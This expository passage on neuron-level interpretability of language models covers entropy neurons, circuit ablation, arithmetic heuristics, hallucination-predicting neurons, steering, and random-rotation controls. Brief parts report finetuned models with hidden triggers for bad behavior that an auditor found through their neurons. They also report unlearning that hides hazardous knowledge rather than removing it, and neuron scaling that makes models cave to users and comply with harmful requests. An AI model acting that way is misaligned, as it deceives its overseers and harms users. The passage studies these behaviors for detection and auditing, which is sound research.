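| Pythia (410M and 1B) | GELU | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | GeGLU | 30–40% |

There is no sign that gating makes the difference, since each level includes both gated and older models. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, may encourage entropy neurons. A Pythia model trained with dropout had more directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores than the same model trained without it. Stolfo and colleagues didn't show that dropout explains the differences between model families.

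The strongest entropy neuron in Llama-2-7B, 31.3228, makes the model's predictions less confident. When Stolfo and colleagues stopped the neuron's activation from rising above its average, the predictions became more confident, and the model's loss fell where they were right and rose where they were wrong. A similar neuron in GPT-2 Small becomes more active when a passage repeats, which is when the model's predictions tend to be very confident. Limiting that neuron lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, by up to 70% on artificially repeated text and up to 20% on natural repetitions.

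In a gated model, it is worth asking whether positive and negative activations of an entropy neuron have the same effect. For a residual stream *x*, the squared length after the neuron writes is

$$\lVert x + a\,w_{\text{down}} \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + 2a\,(x \cdot w_{\text{down}}) + a^2 \lVert w_{\text{down}} \rVert^2$$

If *x* has no component along the output vector, the middle term is zero, and adding or subtracting the vector lengthens the stream by the same amount, so positive and negative activations both reduce confidence. If the stream already points along the output vector, a moderate negative activation shortens it and makes the model more confident. The experiment on neuron 31.3228 tested only activations above the average, so the effect of negative activations remains mostly untested.

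Stolfo and colleagues also describe token-frequency neurons, which shift the predictions towards or away from how often each token occurs in general. When a model is unsure, falling back on general frequencies is a sensible guess. To find the relevant direction, they gave each token *i* a value based on its frequency $p_i$ in the training data:

$$v_i = \log p_i - \text{average}(\log p)$$

They then ablated each neuron twice, once normally and once while holding the component of the scores along *v* constant. If the effect mostly disappears the second time, the neuron works by changing how strongly the model favors common tokens. Unlike an entropy neuron, it changes the scores of common and rare tokens by different amounts, so it can change their ranking.

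One such neuron in Pythia-410M brings the predictions closer to the general token frequencies, but it does so by lowering the scores of common tokens and raising those of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. Although this neuron lowers the scores of many tokens, it isn't a suppression neuron, because it acts on the whole vocabulary according to frequency rather than on a specific set of tokens.

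They found token-frequency neurons in Pythia and GPT-2 but did not show any in Llama-2 or Gemma. The method requires token frequencies from the training data, which are available for Pythia. For GPT-2, they used a similar public collection of web text. OLMo would be a good gated model to test next, since its training data are public.

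## Removing and steering neurons to see which ones matter

A description can fit a neuron well even if the model would work just as well without that neuron. The largest Pythia model worked almost as well without its French neuron, and Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many readable neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Other neurons have large effects on predictions but no informative label. To measure importance separately from readability, researchers change activations and see how the model's output changes.

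### Two ways to remove a neuron

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average, and the two can give very different results. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 on every token. Later layers were trained with that nearly constant contribution, so zeroing it puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, and the damage can be large. Mean ablation changes almost nothing, which is the right result if we want to know why the model predicted one token rather than another. If a gated neuron's activation is 3 on half of the tokens and −3 on the rest, its average is zero, so the two methods are identical for that neuron.

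Other neurons may do the same job as the one removed, so researchers often test a whole circuit, a small set of components that together produce some behavior. Let *m* measure the behavior, *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and ∅ the model with every candidate component ablated. Two scores then describe the circuit:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

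Here *m*(*C*) is the result when only the circuit keeps its real activations, and *m*(*M* ∖ *C*) is the result when only the circuit loses them. Suppose *m* is 5 in the full model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 0.9. If removing the circuit leaves 1.2, its completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. Both scores are necessary because neurons can back each other up. If two neurons do the same job, a circuit with only one of them can be perfectly faithful, but the other keeps working when the circuit is removed, which keeps the completeness score above 0.

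### Choosing between "has" and "have"

Arora and colleagues used these scores to find out how many neurons Llama-3.1-8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Their benchmark has four sentence templates. In one, the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and "The secretary near the cars" with "has". For each template, they selected a circuit of neurons using 300 such pairs and tested it on 40 others. The measure *m* was the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

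Ablating hundreds of thousands of neurons one at a time would be slow, so they estimated each neuron's importance from gradients. Their first method was integrated gradients (IG):

$$\text{IG}(a) = (a - a') \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a' + t(a - a')} dt$$

where *a* is the neuron's activation in the original sentence and *a*′ its activation in the other sentence of the pair. The integral averages the gradient along the path between the two, in case the gradient at one end is unusually steep or flat. They approximated it with ten steps, then built circuits from the highest-scoring neurons.

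Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits built from the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs. Earlier circuit studies had used those outputs to represent neurons in comparisons with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although the outputs come after the down projection and have no privileged basis. Much of the SAEs' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing them with MLP outputs instead of the neurons themselves. With IG, though, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits.

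A better estimate of importance closed the remaining gap. *RelP* (Jafari and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient methods with activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another prompt and measures the effect directly. The paper's method, also called RelP, matched those measurements more closely than an ordinary gradient estimate did in GPT-2, Pythia, and the gated models Qwen2 and Gemma 2. Arora and colleagues developed the method at the same time and were the first to apply it to individual neurons.

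RelP computes gradients through a simplified copy of the model. The copy holds fixed the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the sigmoid inside each Swish function, at the values they have on the current input. The final tests use the original model. Since Swish(*z*) is *z* times the sigmoid of *z*, a gated neuron in the copy computes

$$a = s\,g\,u$$

where *g* is the gate value, *u* the up value and *s* the fixed sigmoid. To credit an input, the method multiplies it by its gradient. The gradient with respect to *g* is *su*, so the gate value gets *sgu*. The up value gets *sgu* as well, and the total is 2*a*, twice what the neuron actually produced. With a gate value of 2 and an up value of 3, for example, the activation is 5.3 but the credit adds up to 10.6.

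The "half rule" corrects this by halving the gradient at every such product, giving each reading 2.65 in the example. Without it, a path through three gated layers would get eight times the credit it should. GELU and ReLU neurons don't need the rule because they have only one reading. The equal split is a convention. The activation would be zero if either value were, so we can't tell from the score whether the gate or the up value explains why the neuron fired.

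With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly the number of units the SAE circuits needed. RelP takes one backward pass, while IG took ten. The 200 may include the same neuron more than once, because a neuron counts separately at each token position. The ordering also held when Arora and colleagues used single sentences instead of sentence pairs, and zero ablation instead of mean ablation. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which use GeGLU, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits on MLP outputs and competitive with SAE circuits.

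The result shows only that the 200 neurons determine whether the verb is singular or plural when the rest of the model is ready to produce a verb, not that they handle all of subject–verb agreement. Taking the difference between the two verb scores cancels anything that raises both equally. Averaging over sentences from one template also preserves what those sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next.

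Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 neurons for the template with the secretaries and the cars. At the subject and the preposition after it, the top neurons are mostly in middle layers and represent whether the noun is singular or plural. At the last word before the verb, the top neurons are in very late layers and represent whether the verb is singular or plural. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 is very readable, since it fires positively on plural nouns in several languages.

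The role of neuron 13476 in layer 30 is less obvious. The automated description of its positive pole mentions the names of scholars, which fits the passages. But Arora and colleagues noticed that the neuron fires at the end of phrases such as "Chen and Sandino", where two names joined by "and" need a plural verb. The description leaves out this property, which makes the neuron useful here. The negative pole fires on plural forms in other languages, such as German "werden", so the two poles have more in common than separate descriptions would suggest.

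### From Dallas to Austin

Agreement involves a choice between two words. To test a longer chain of reasoning, Arora and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic researchers had earlier found these steps in one of their own models by training a replacement for its MLP layers. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons themselves.

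For the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five likeliest next tokens. From these, Arora and colleagues picked 23 whose descriptions were particularly meaningful, and sorted them by hand:

| Group | Neurons | Example of what one responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | Statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Various places in Texas |
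| Texas | 2 | (no separate label given) |
| Say a capital | 4 | "is", in statements about state capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the group's label. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

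Arora and colleagues individually tested one neuron from the "say a capital" group, 23.8079, which does this job when its activation is negative. Across all 50 questions, they multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, and could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the examples. A single gated neuron can therefore have a clear description and a large effect that matches it.

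We can't judge how readable the other 234 neurons are from these 23, because Arora and colleagues picked the 23 for their descriptions. The labels also depend on knowing the expected steps. Few people who saw only "words ending in 'un'" would guess that the neuron helps the model output "Austin", and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston. The steering test is better evidence than the labels because the model's answer could have contradicted them, although Arora and colleagues chose a factor for each group, which left some room to find a good result.

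Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from the traced circuits by hand, each from a different layer between 2 and 23. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions. They are always active and don't seem to carry anything specific to the task. A neuron's importance score depends heavily on what its activation is compared with. The capitals task had no paired question, so RelP compared each activation with zero, and a neuron that is always strongly active can then score highly on everything. These neurons would probably have dropped out if the score had used the change between two similar questions. Leaving them out makes sense for explaining why the answer was Austin, but a full account of the model would need to explain what they do.

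Arora and colleagues say their main limitation is that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better descriptions and for principled ways of grouping neurons, and have since built an automated pipeline for this.

### Arithmetic by many small rules

Arithmetic makes grouping easier because the possible inputs form a grid. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts such as "226 – 68 =" and replaced one activation at a time with its value from a different problem. Most of the computation that produces the answer happens in the MLP layers of the second half of the network. In each of these layers, about 200 neurons (roughly 1.5%) were enough for high faithfulness on one operation. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

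To interpret a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers, and many of the plots show simple patterns. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its output vector promotes the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls in a certain range, and pass this information to later layers without promoting an answer directly. Each neuron adds a little to the right answer's score, and together they usually give it the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" because the model combines many simple rules instead of following a general procedure or looking up each problem.

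An automated classifier assigned 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. A neuron qualified for a rule if more than 60% of the prompts that activated it most strongly were among those the rule should cover. The researchers defined the rules after looking at the plots, and acknowledge that this imposes human categories on the model. The 91% also applies only to arithmetic prompts. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 may respond to something different in a news article, so the figure doesn't estimate how many neurons respond to only one thing.

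The ablations support the labels. When Nikankin and colleagues zeroed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems covered by the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero because each problem involves several rules and neurons don't always fire when their rule applies. Zeroing neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy much more than zeroing the same number from rules that don't.

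They report similar results for Llama-3-70B and for Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, which have no gating. Models with and without gating evidently both split arithmetic into small, readable rules. But each number in the prompts fit in a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

Arora and colleagues found neurons of the same kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by tracing circuits for 10,000 additions. For each last digit, they found a neuron whose importance separated sums ending in that digit from the rest with an AUROC of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1. (AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and a value near 0 is as informative as one near 1.) Another neuron distinguished odd sums from even ones.

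### Neurons that predict hallucination

Arithmetic has exact rules to compare a neuron with. Hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer, doesn't, and here a small set of neurons can predict a behavior without anyone being able to say what they represent. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for such neurons in six gated models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families:

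1. Ask each trivia question ten times, and keep 1,000 questions that the model always gets right and 1,000 that it always gets wrong without admitting ignorance.
2. At the words that contain the answer, measure each neuron's contribution as the length of the vector it writes, divided by the length of the layer's whole output.
3. Train a linear classifier to pick out wrong answers from these contributions, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.
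4. Call the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

The second step uses only lengths, so for a gated neuron it does not distinguish between two opposite effects, adding the output vector and subtracting it.

The selected neurons make up less than 0.1% of each model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reported share works out at about nine neurons. The table shows how often classifiers using H-Neurons, or equally many random neurons, correctly told true answers from false ones. The biomedical and invented questions test whether the signal carries over, because the classifiers trained only on trivia:

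| Model | Neurons | Trivia | Biomedical questions | Questions about invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | H-Neurons | 78.4% | 75.5% | 91.1% |
| | Random | 61.7% | 59.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | H-Neurons | 83.6% | 72.0% | 95.9% |
| | Random | 65.2% | 61.8% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | H-Neurons | 70.1% | 66.0% | 43.1% |
| | Random | 56.1% | 52.9% | 50.6% |

The H-Neurons usually do better by 10 points or more, except with Llama-3.1-8B on invented things, where they do worse than both random neurons and guessing.

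Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The trend had exceptions, and small models changed more than large ones. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply at the expense of accuracy. They also warn that scaling neuron activations alone isn't enough to control hallucination without making the model less helpful.

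Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) found a weaker effect from zeroing neurons when they adapted the method for Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Detection worked again for Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia using nine neurons and 0.97 on biomedical questions using eight. But setting the nine neurons to zero changed Gemma's accuracy on trivia by only 2.4 points, and the same test on MedGemma changed its accuracy on biomedical questions by 0.9 points. Both changes were statistically significant, and zeroing random neurons from the same layers didn't reproduce them.

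Accuracy fell in both cases. If these neurons caused false answers, removing them should have raised it. It fell possibly because Cavus and colleagues selected every neuron with a nonzero weight, including any whose activity predicts a correct answer, whereas Gao and colleagues scaled only those that predict a wrong one.

Other neurons would also have worked. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across three datasets had an absolute correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron outside the set. The penalty in the third step tends to keep one neuron from such a group, more or less arbitrarily, and drop the rest. When Cavus and colleagues retrained the classifier on resampled data, the selected sets had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.45 to 0.69, depending on the dataset. No neuron was selected for all three datasets.

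There is good evidence that a few neurons can be used to detect a likely hallucination, but little evidence that hallucination is located in them. Neither result makes the neurons readable, because a positive weight in a classifier shows only that a neuron tends to be more active when the model is wrong. An explanation would also have to identify what the neuron responds to in those cases, and why.

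### How many neurons a token needs

Circuits cover one behavior at a time. For a broader view, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the MLP layers the model needs for ordinary text. At each token in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the router picks experts with 4,096 neurons in total in each layer. Keeping only the 320 strongest of these activations and removing the other 92.2% raised the loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability.

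Someone explaining a single prediction can therefore ignore most of the weak activations in the chosen experts and still account for nearly all of the model's performance, on average. But the average can hide damage to particular abilities. Tigges and colleagues describe a separate step that uses what they call "double-negative activations" to restore the model's reasoning, so the loss evidently didn't reflect everything the weak activations do.

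The figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Each layer has a shared expert that processes every token, and the experiment removed none of its neurons. inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when the shared experts' neurons are included. If all the neurons are ranked together instead, the model needs 12% to stay within the same loss budget.

Applying that budget to 23 open models, inneratom-ai found that the share a model needs falls as models get larger. In Gemma 3, it goes from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed on each token rises about twentyfold. The number rises in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models:

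| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share is encouraging if the question is whether a typical neuron can be ignored most of the time. The rising number matters more to anyone who wants to explain a whole prediction. At the 3.6 minutes per neuron that the expert describing Llama's neurons needed, reading 286,000 neurons would take more than eight years of full-time work, for one token. (Many of the same descriptions would serve for the next token.)

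These counts are probably higher than necessary. Both studies keep the activations that are largest in magnitude, but a neuron with a large activation can have a short output vector or no effect on the current prediction. Ranking neurons by estimated effect, as Arora and colleagues do, might lower the counts. They would still be unlikely to fall to a few hundred, because the 200 neurons for verb agreement explain one choice between two words, while the loss depends on everything the model predicts.

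These percentages don't measure how many neurons have a clear meaning. A neuron that is among the weakest on one token may be among the strongest on the next, so the model needs far more of its neurons over a whole document than at any one point. Sparse activity makes it easier to find which neurons to read, but doesn't guarantee that they will make sense.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

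A more practical test is whether people can use neurons without first explaining the whole network. Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text, and these generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers. A trained classifier can combine many weak signals, so the result suggests that individual neurons capture much, but not all, of what one would want to detect.

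Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Shone and Dunlap added neurons' output vectors directly to the residual stream, whereas Arora and colleagues multiplied activations. Doubling an activation of 0.01 has almost no effect, but adding the output vector works whether or not the gate is open. Successful steering shows that the output vector has a usable effect, though not when the model itself would use it. The user also has to choose the right sign, since some neurons, like the "John" neuron, work by subtracting their output vectors.

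Shone and Dunlap also compared models' neurons before and after finetuning. Some of the finetuned models had hidden triggers for bad behavior, and examining neurons helped an auditor find what the training had done. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, so descriptions of the original model's neurons may remain useful after finetuning. In models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

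The *Neuron Persona Library* shows how much one output vector can change a model's replies. Of Qwen3-8B's 884,736 replies to "Who are you?", 34,220 (about 4%) described the model as someone or something other than an AI. For example, pushing up one neuron in layer 7 produced a reply that described the model as a smallpox virus.

The library's makers added or subtracted one neuron's output vector at a time, scaled to 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream, and tried smaller amounts only if the reply was incoherent. Adding a vector longer than the whole stream is far from a neuron's normal behavior. The replies also vary somewhat between batches. When the makers reran 580 clear personas in different batches, 536 reappeared, and about a third of strongly pushed replies changed in some way when only the batch changed. A persona is therefore weak evidence about what a neuron normally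 does. Measuring how much of the persona comes from the neuron's own direction would require pushing the model equally hard along random directions.

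## Checking against random rotations and other controls

For the persona results, as for almost every finding about readable neurons, we need to know whether a random direction in the same space would have looked just as good. Random directions can look meaningful when people judge them by their strongest activations, because similar passages produce similar hidden vectors. Suppose a corpus covers 1,000 topics, and each topic shifts the hidden vector in its own way. A random direction's average activation then differs from topic to topic. If these averages behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Passages on that topic could fill most of a list of the 20 strongest activations. Anyone who read the list would find a theme, even though the direction plays no special part in the model.

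*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such errors to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. Someone who searches 458,752 neurons for a good example runs a similar risk. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against an explicit alternative. For neurons, the obvious alternative is that the neuron axes are no more readable than randomly rotated ones.

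### Rotating the hidden vector

The random-rotation control replaces the neuron axes with random ones and leaves everything else alone:

1. Run the model on text and record one MLP layer's hidden vector *h*, whose coordinates are the neurons' activations.
2. Draw a random orthogonal matrix *R*, which rotates vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them.
3. Replace *h* by *Rh*, and the down projection *W* by *WR*ᵀ.
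4. Treat each coordinate of *Rh* as if it were a neuron, and repeat the original measurement.

For an orthogonal matrix, *R*ᵀ*R* is the identity, so the layer's output stays the same:

$$(W R^\top)(R h) = W (R^\top R)\, h = W h$$

Each new axis's activation is a weighted sum of all the neurons' activations, and its output vector is a sum of their output vectors with the same weights. The model's predictions don't change, so any difference in readability must come from the choice of axes.

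In a gated layer, the rotation has to come after the multiplication. Suppose two neurons have Swish outputs of (1, 0) and up values of (1, 0), so their activations are (1, 0). If we rotate both pairs by 45 degrees first, each becomes (0.71, 0.71). Their product is (0.5, 0.5), and rotating it back gives (0.71, 0) instead of (1, 0). The multiplication therefore makes the neuron axes privileged, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that features often don't line up with such axes.

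A rotation can mix clear neurons together. For example, a layer might have one neuron for French and one for code, with activations of (4, 0) on French text and (0, 4) on code. A 45-degree rotation changes these to (2.8, 2.8) and (−2.8, 2.8), so each new axis responds to both French and code.

The second new axis is at 2.8 for both French and code, so it looks like an ordinary polysemantic neuron. The first is at 2.8 for French and −2.8 for code, so someone who described its poles separately would find one clear trigger at each. With thousands of neurons, separate descriptions no longer isolate single triggers, because each pole of a rotated axis mixes about half of the neurons. Even so, a fair comparison has to describe neurons and rotated axes the same way, because giving two descriptions to each neuron and only one to each rotated axis would favor the neurons for reasons unrelated to their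 meaning.

A second example uses excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, the value for a normal distribution. If a unit's activation is 1 on a share *p* of tokens and 0 on the rest, its excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa = \frac{1 - 6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

which is about 95 for *p* = 0.01. For independent units of this kind, a direction with weights $r_i$, whose squares add up to 1, has an excess kurtosis of

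$$\kappa(r) = 95 \sum_i r_i^4$$

A neuron axis has a single weight of 1, so it keeps the full excess kurtosis of 95. An equal mix of 100 units has weights of 0.1, so the sum of their fourth powers is 0.01 and the excess kurtosis is 0.95. For a random direction across the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the sum averages about 0.0002, which gives an excess kurtosis of about 0.02. Activations along that direction would be nearly normally distributed. Real neurons are correlated, so the actual drop should be smaller.

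If rotation removes most of the kurtosis, activity is concentrated on the neuron axes, but the neurons aren't necessarily readable. A unit that fired on a random 1% of tokens would have an excess kurtosis of 95, yet no description could predict when it fired. Researchers therefore need to repeat the description test on the rotated axes.

### Neurons against random directions

In the first well-known comparison, in 2013, Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images that most strongly activated individual neurons in image-recognition networks, and those that most strongly activated random combinations of neurons. The neurons were no easier to interpret than the combinations. This could mean that the neuron axes weren't special, or that it's too easy to find themes in lists of top examples.

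Scoring descriptions separates the two better. Bills and colleagues tried this in the second-to-last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Random neurons averaged 0.147 on their correlation score, and random directions averaged 0.061. They then adjusted directions step by step to make them easier to explain, which raised the average to 0.718. So neurons did more than twice as well as random directions, but most were still poorly explained, and some other directions were far easier to explain. (The last figure flatters those directions somewhat, since the team had tuned them for the score.)

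Cunningham and colleagues (2023) also compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in Pythia with random directions and the model's own axes. The SAE features scored higher than both, but the main comparison was in the residual stream, so it is weak evidence about neurons. Gurnee and colleagues also included something close to a rotation control in their search for universal neurons in GPT-2.

*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports strong evidence that only certain bases lead to good representations, which suggests that a network may not work equally well with other axes. This is a reason to take the native axes seriously, but a network can depend on its axes without people being able to read them.

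All the language models in these experiments had elementwise activations. There is much less evidence for gated models. Tigges and colleagues included random-direction baselines in the part of their Qwen study that sorts a neuron's firings by circuit. Their headline figures, however, are for neurons alone. The 95% detection accuracy comes from a comparison with random text rather than random directions. It would be much less impressive if a judge could predict the firings of a rotated axis 85% of the time than if the judge got only 55%.

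Geometry provides a partial check on Goodfire's sparsity result. A random rotation keeps a vector's length but randomizes its direction, so the new coordinates behave like draws from a normal distribution. The largest 320 of 4,096 such coordinates hold about 38% of the vector's squared length, whatever the original vector was. If the strongest 320 neurons hold much more than that, the neuron axes are better for pruning than random ones. To find out how much better, someone would have to keep the largest 320 rotated coordinates, drop the rest, and see how far the loss rises above the 2.9% that Goodfire measured for neurons.

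Few studies have run full rotation tests on the hidden vectors of Llama, Mistral or Gemma, which is odd given how much of the dispute depends on them. Cost is unlikely to be the reason. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the rotation matrix *R* has about 206 million entries, slightly more than the layer's own 176 million weights. Choi and colleagues paid under five cents per neuron for descriptions of Llama's neurons. At that rate, describing 1,000 rotated axes would cost less than $50, plus the computing time to run the model over the corpus again.

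### A rotation test on the residual stream

*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports a full rotation test that includes gated models, but only for the coordinates of the residual stream. It covers 12 models: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba (which isn't a transformer), one Pythia, and four transformers with gated MLP layers (two Llama 3.2 models, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen3 0.6B).

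They asked how well single axes match something outside the model. For each target they picked the axis with the highest correlation, positive or negative, on one part of the data, and measured the correlation on another part. They then rotated the axes by degrees towards a random orientation, measuring again at each step, and averaged the results over ten random rotations. The targets were of three kinds:

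- the axes of another language model reading the same 627 sentences
- the responses of small regions of the brain's language network, recorded while people read those sentences
- linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how strongly a word relates to each of the senses

The table shows how much higher the average correlation was with the native axes than with fully rotated ones:

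| Target | Advantage of native axes | Cases with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, first set of sentences | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain responses, second set | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Endings of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammar | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Word categories (caterpillars are insects) | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
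| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The advantage of native axes is very consistent but fairly small. Between language models, for example, the correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. Two copies of Pythia-160M trained from different random seeds had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for unrelated models.

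De Varda and colleagues also searched for the best possible rotation. It beat the native axes for every model and target, usually by a wide margin, which is why they call the axes only "partially canonical". For the linguistic features, this gap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if a direction predicts a feature better than the best single axis does, some rotation will always put an axis along it. The feature tasks have 23 targets in total, and every model here has at least 768 dimensions, so one rotation can serve all the targets if their directions aren't too similar. De Varda and colleagues fitted a single shared rotation and found that it did. The gap in comparisons between language models is harder to explain this way, because those comparisons have hundreds or thousands of targets.

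These axes aren't neurons in the sense used so far, and the architecture alone gives little reason for them to be special. Most of the effect seems to come from training. In Pythia models of five sizes, the advantage of the native axes was 0.003 at the start of training, which could be chance, and 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the native axes differently from rotated ones. Another is that some stream coordinates may get most of their input from a few MLP neurons and take on their selectivity. If so, that would be indirect evidence that the neurons' axes are special too, but nobody has tested this explanation in this setting.

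Two design choices matter for repeating the test on neurons. De Varda and colleagues averaged activations over whole sentences, which would hide a neuron that fires on a single word. They also left out the first token, and the last one where it was punctuation or a special token, because activations there were often orders of magnitude larger and inflated the results. In a hidden vector, the same problem could make rotated axes look readable. Suppose one neuron reaches 1,000 on the first token of every text, while the others stay around 1. A random rotation would spread that value over all 14,336 axes, with a typical magnitude of about 8 on each. Nearly every rotated axis would then have its most extreme values, positive or negative, on first tokens, and "fires at the start of the text" would describe thousands of meaningless axes very well.

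*Bag of Dims* comes to a more favorable conclusion about native coordinates. It reports that counting sign agreements across dimensions detects 175 categories of tokens with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. A trained probe adds only 0.018, so it concludes that learning a rotation helps very little. This is compatible with the result from de Varda and colleagues, who allowed only the best single coordinate, because a category can be easy to read from many coordinates together even if no single coordinate represents it.

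### Good scores from untrained networks

A rotation keeps the trained model and changes the axes. One can also keep the measuring procedure and take away the training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

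- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- a model with random weights that have the same mean and variance as the trained ones
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings left in place
- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise instead of an embedding at every token

For each version, they trained SAEs on 100 million tokens and sampled 100 features per SAE. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe the features and to perform the fuzzing test.

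In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well, while the noise control was near chance. In the smallest models the random versions did relatively worse. (Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, which fits this trend.)

A random transformer hasn't learned anything, but its activations still contain information about the input token, because each token always starts from the same vector. An SAE can turn this information into features that fire on one word, which are very easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it was lower and did not grow, but the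 description score did not reflect this difference.

Paulo and colleagues had tried the reverse combination, an SAE with random weights on a trained Llama, and it scored barely above chance. The two experiments suggest that a high score depends much more on fitting the SAE to the activations than on whether the model has learned anything. A good score shows that the description matches the activations, but it can't show that training produced the pattern or that the model uses it.

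Neurons are probably less exposed to this problem because nobody fits them to the activations afterward. An untrained model's neurons are random mixtures of their inputs, so each would respond to whatever tokens happened to match its weights, and most should be hard to describe. This prediction would be worth testing on a gated model, because a token detector (a neuron that fires on one word) gets an excellent score even if it does nothing that an untrained network couldn't do. Ablation is a useful complement, because an untrained network has no good predictions to damage.

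### What each control can show

Papers often report that neurons beat "a random baseline", which can mean several different comparisons:

| Control | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Random neurons | Whether the chosen neurons differ from other neurons |
| Random directions | Whether a neuron does better than an arbitrary mixture of neurons |
| Random rotation | Whether the neuron axes as a set do better than another complete set |
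| MLP outputs | Whether the hidden vector is a better place to look than the layer's output |
| Shuffled weights | Whether the result depends on how the weights are arranged |
| Untrained network | Whether the result depends on training |

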